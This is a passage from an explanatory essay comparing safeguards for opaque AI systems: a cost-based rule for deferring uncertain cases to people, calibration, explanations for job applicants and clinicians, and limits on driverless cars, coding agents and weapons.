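Deferral is a limit that depends on the case. The system decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. Punzi and colleagues call this "Learn to Abstain". The person decides the deferred cases independently, rather than checking the machine's answers as an overseer would, and nobody reviews the cases the system decides.

Suppose a wrong decision costs C, a review costs r, and the reviewer gets the case wrong with probability e. If the system is wrong with probability p, letting it decide costs pC on average. Sending the case to the reviewer costs r + eC. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

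pC > r + eC

or, dividing by C,

p > r/C + e

With C = 1,000, r = 20 and e = 0.03, the threshold is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so the system should decide alone when it is at least 95% confident, assuming its confidence is accurate. The table applies the rule to 1,000 hypothetical cases.

| System's confidence | Cases | Total cost if the system decides | Total cost if a person decides | Who should decide |
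|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8,000 | 40,000 | System |
| 90% | 150 | 15,000 | 7,500 | Person |
| 60% | 50 | 20,000 | 2,500 | Person |

The rule costs 18,000 in total, compared with 43,000 for leaving everything to the system and 50,000 for reviewing everything. The organisation skips four-fifths of the reviews and still makes fewer costly mistakes than the system would alone.

Higher stakes justify more review, but only up to a point. As C grows, r/C shrinks towards zero, but the threshold never falls below e, so however serious the mistake, the rule does not send a case to a reviewer who is more likely than the system to make it. The reviewer's average error rate may also be the wrong value for e, because cases that are difficult for the system may be difficult for people too. If the reviewer gets 20% of deferred cases wrong, the threshold rises to 22%, and the system should keep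 the cases in which its confidence is 90%.

The rule fails when the system reports high confidence in wrong decisions. Suppose 100 of the 800 cases at 99% confidence come from recent immigrants, whose records look different from those in the training data, and the system is wrong about 30% of them. These cases cost 30,000 instead of the expected 1,000, which raises the total from 18,000 to 47,000. Having a person decide them would have cost 5,000, but the rule never sends them to a person because it uses only the stated confidence.

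The X-ray network that missed nearly every case of edema at Stanford had a similar problem. An organisation can add a check for cases unlike the training data, but the check may miss differences its designers did not anticipate. It can also have people review a random sample of the confident decisions. In the example, a sample of 60 would include at least one error about 94% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error, which may be impossible until the borrower repays or defaults.

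A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. It can achieve this without anyone understanding how it reaches its answers, so accurate confidence is a separate goal from explaining decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research that might help prevent human extinction from AI, lists transparency, calibrated confidence reports, and shutdown and handoff as different research directions.

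### Reasons people need even from a reliable system

The argument that reliability can replace transparency assumes that people want explanations mainly to find out whether a system works. Vaassen imagines a system, GOV-1, that is known to work. It uses a questionnaire to select candidates for government jobs, and no team of people or rival program does it better. It is fair, rejected applicants can ask for a decision made another way, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the applicants' answers.

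If an opaque system selects applicants for government jobs, a student who wants one cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, go on an exchange programme or stay in the student union. Vaassen argues that this undermines the student's autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. More testing would not help, because the problem remains even when the system is perfectly reliable. The argument also avoids a double standard, since a human committee with secret criteria would do the same harm.

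The student needs to know before applying which changes to an application would alter the result, because a letter sent after a refusal comes too late to guide years of study. Providing this information does not require access to the inside of the model. Vaassen suggests drawing a "glass box" around the system by recording how its outputs vary with its inputs, then telling people about the patterns that hold across many applicants. The same advice will not suit everyone, since people may differ in whether they find it easier to get a better-paid job or to move house.

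Publishing the patterns could make GOV-1's selections worse. If exchange programmes predict success because adventurous students choose them, they will predict it less well once every applicant signs up. The government might then have to choose between the best selection and a process that applicants can plan for. The argument also applies only to decisions that people can reasonably prepare for, which excludes decisions such as how a taxi brakes.

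Clinicians need something different, because they have to combine a system's output with facts it lacks. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients with the same measurements at one moment. One is recovering and ready to go home, while the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both.

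A doctor who knows that a patient is getting worse can adjust the model's prediction correctly only if they know whether it already takes that trend into account. Suppose the model gives a 10% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the worsening trend triples the odds, they become 3 to 9, and the risk is 25%. But if the model already used the trend, the risk is still 10%, and the doctor who raises it to 25% has counted the same evidence twice. A list of the model's inputs would prevent this mistake, even if it didn't show how the model weighs them.

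Sokol and colleagues also show how tests on stored records can mislead. Developers often treat a laboratory result as available from the moment staff took the sample, although in practice it arrives later. The model scores well in the test partly because it uses results it would not yet have at the bedside. Trials with new patients would expose this problem, but Sokol and colleagues note that developers rarely run them.

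### Who decides where the limits go?

People who set limits and deferral rules still have to make choices that testing cannot settle, such as the value of C. A lender that counts only its own lost profit might set C at 200 for a mistaken refusal. With r = 20 and e = 0.03, the threshold is 13%, so the system decides alone when it is 90% confident and so has a 10% chance of error. If the lender also counted the applicant's loss and set C at 1,000, the threshold would fall to 5% and a person would decide the same case. An applicant might reasonably want to know which figure the lender used, and that requires the lender to be open about its choices, even if the model is opaque.

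Choosing a limit also takes some knowledge of where the system is likely to fail. Waymo stopped its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026, saying it needed to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to *Data*, so the company evidently did not wait for crashes there. It could restrict its cars because it had identified a type of road where they might have trouble. The users of an opaque weapon may not know in advance where it is likely to fail.

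Wood and Rebera think trained human judgement can fill part of this gap. They draw on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, in which a good decision depends on the character and experience of the person making it. An experienced officer can recognise that an attack would be wrong, even if a targeting system has correctly identified enemy combatants and no rule covers the case. Wood and Rebera argue that people with well-developed judgement can use a system responsibly without fully understanding it, provided they know enough about what it does. They want armed forces and other organisations to train this judgement rather than rely on technical explanations alone.

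They also describe judgement as a finite resource, which is a useful warning against asking someone to approve hundreds of actions a day. An organisation could reserve people's judgement for deciding where to use a system and for cases that seem wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code may already do much the same.

Wood and Rebera make a philosophical argument and do not test whether such training makes people better at using opaque systems. An officer can have good character and still not know that an image classifier mistakes a certain kind of tool for a rifle. People presumably have to watch a machine succeed and fail to develop intuition about it, which is possible with a coding agent but much harder with a weapon they seldom use. The argument also requires that users know enough about the system, which brings back some of the need for transparency.

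### Which safeguard suits which use?

Testing is most useful when a system meets many similar cases and its mistakes soon become obvious, and fixed limits when someone can describe the harm in advance and has the power to prevent it. Transparency is harder to replace in decisions about loans and jobs, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to prove the system wrong, and the people affected can use the reasons for the decision.

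| Use | Most suitable safeguard | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Published crash rates, with limits on where the cars drive | Rare deaths and unfamiliar cities |
| Scans for a single disease | Trials at each hospital, with deferral of uncertain scans | Confident errors after patients or equipment change |
| Insulin pumps | A separate check on every dose | Wrong readings or assumptions about the patient |
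| Coding agents | Restricted permissions and automated checks | Damage the agent can do within its permissions |
| Sepsis warnings | Trials with new patients, and a clear list of inputs | Facts that neither the model nor the doctor has |
| Loans and hiring | A readable model, or reasons checked by altering applications | Applicants who learn to game the criteria |
| Autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, and strict limits on time and place | Mistakes that nobody thought to test for |

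Rudin's advice to try a readable model first suits loan decisions but not coding agents, whose users have to rely mainly on limits. Those limits can be loose where mistakes are easy to undo. An agent that works on a copy of a program can make a hundred bad changes without doing much harm, provided someone tests the result before it replaces the original.
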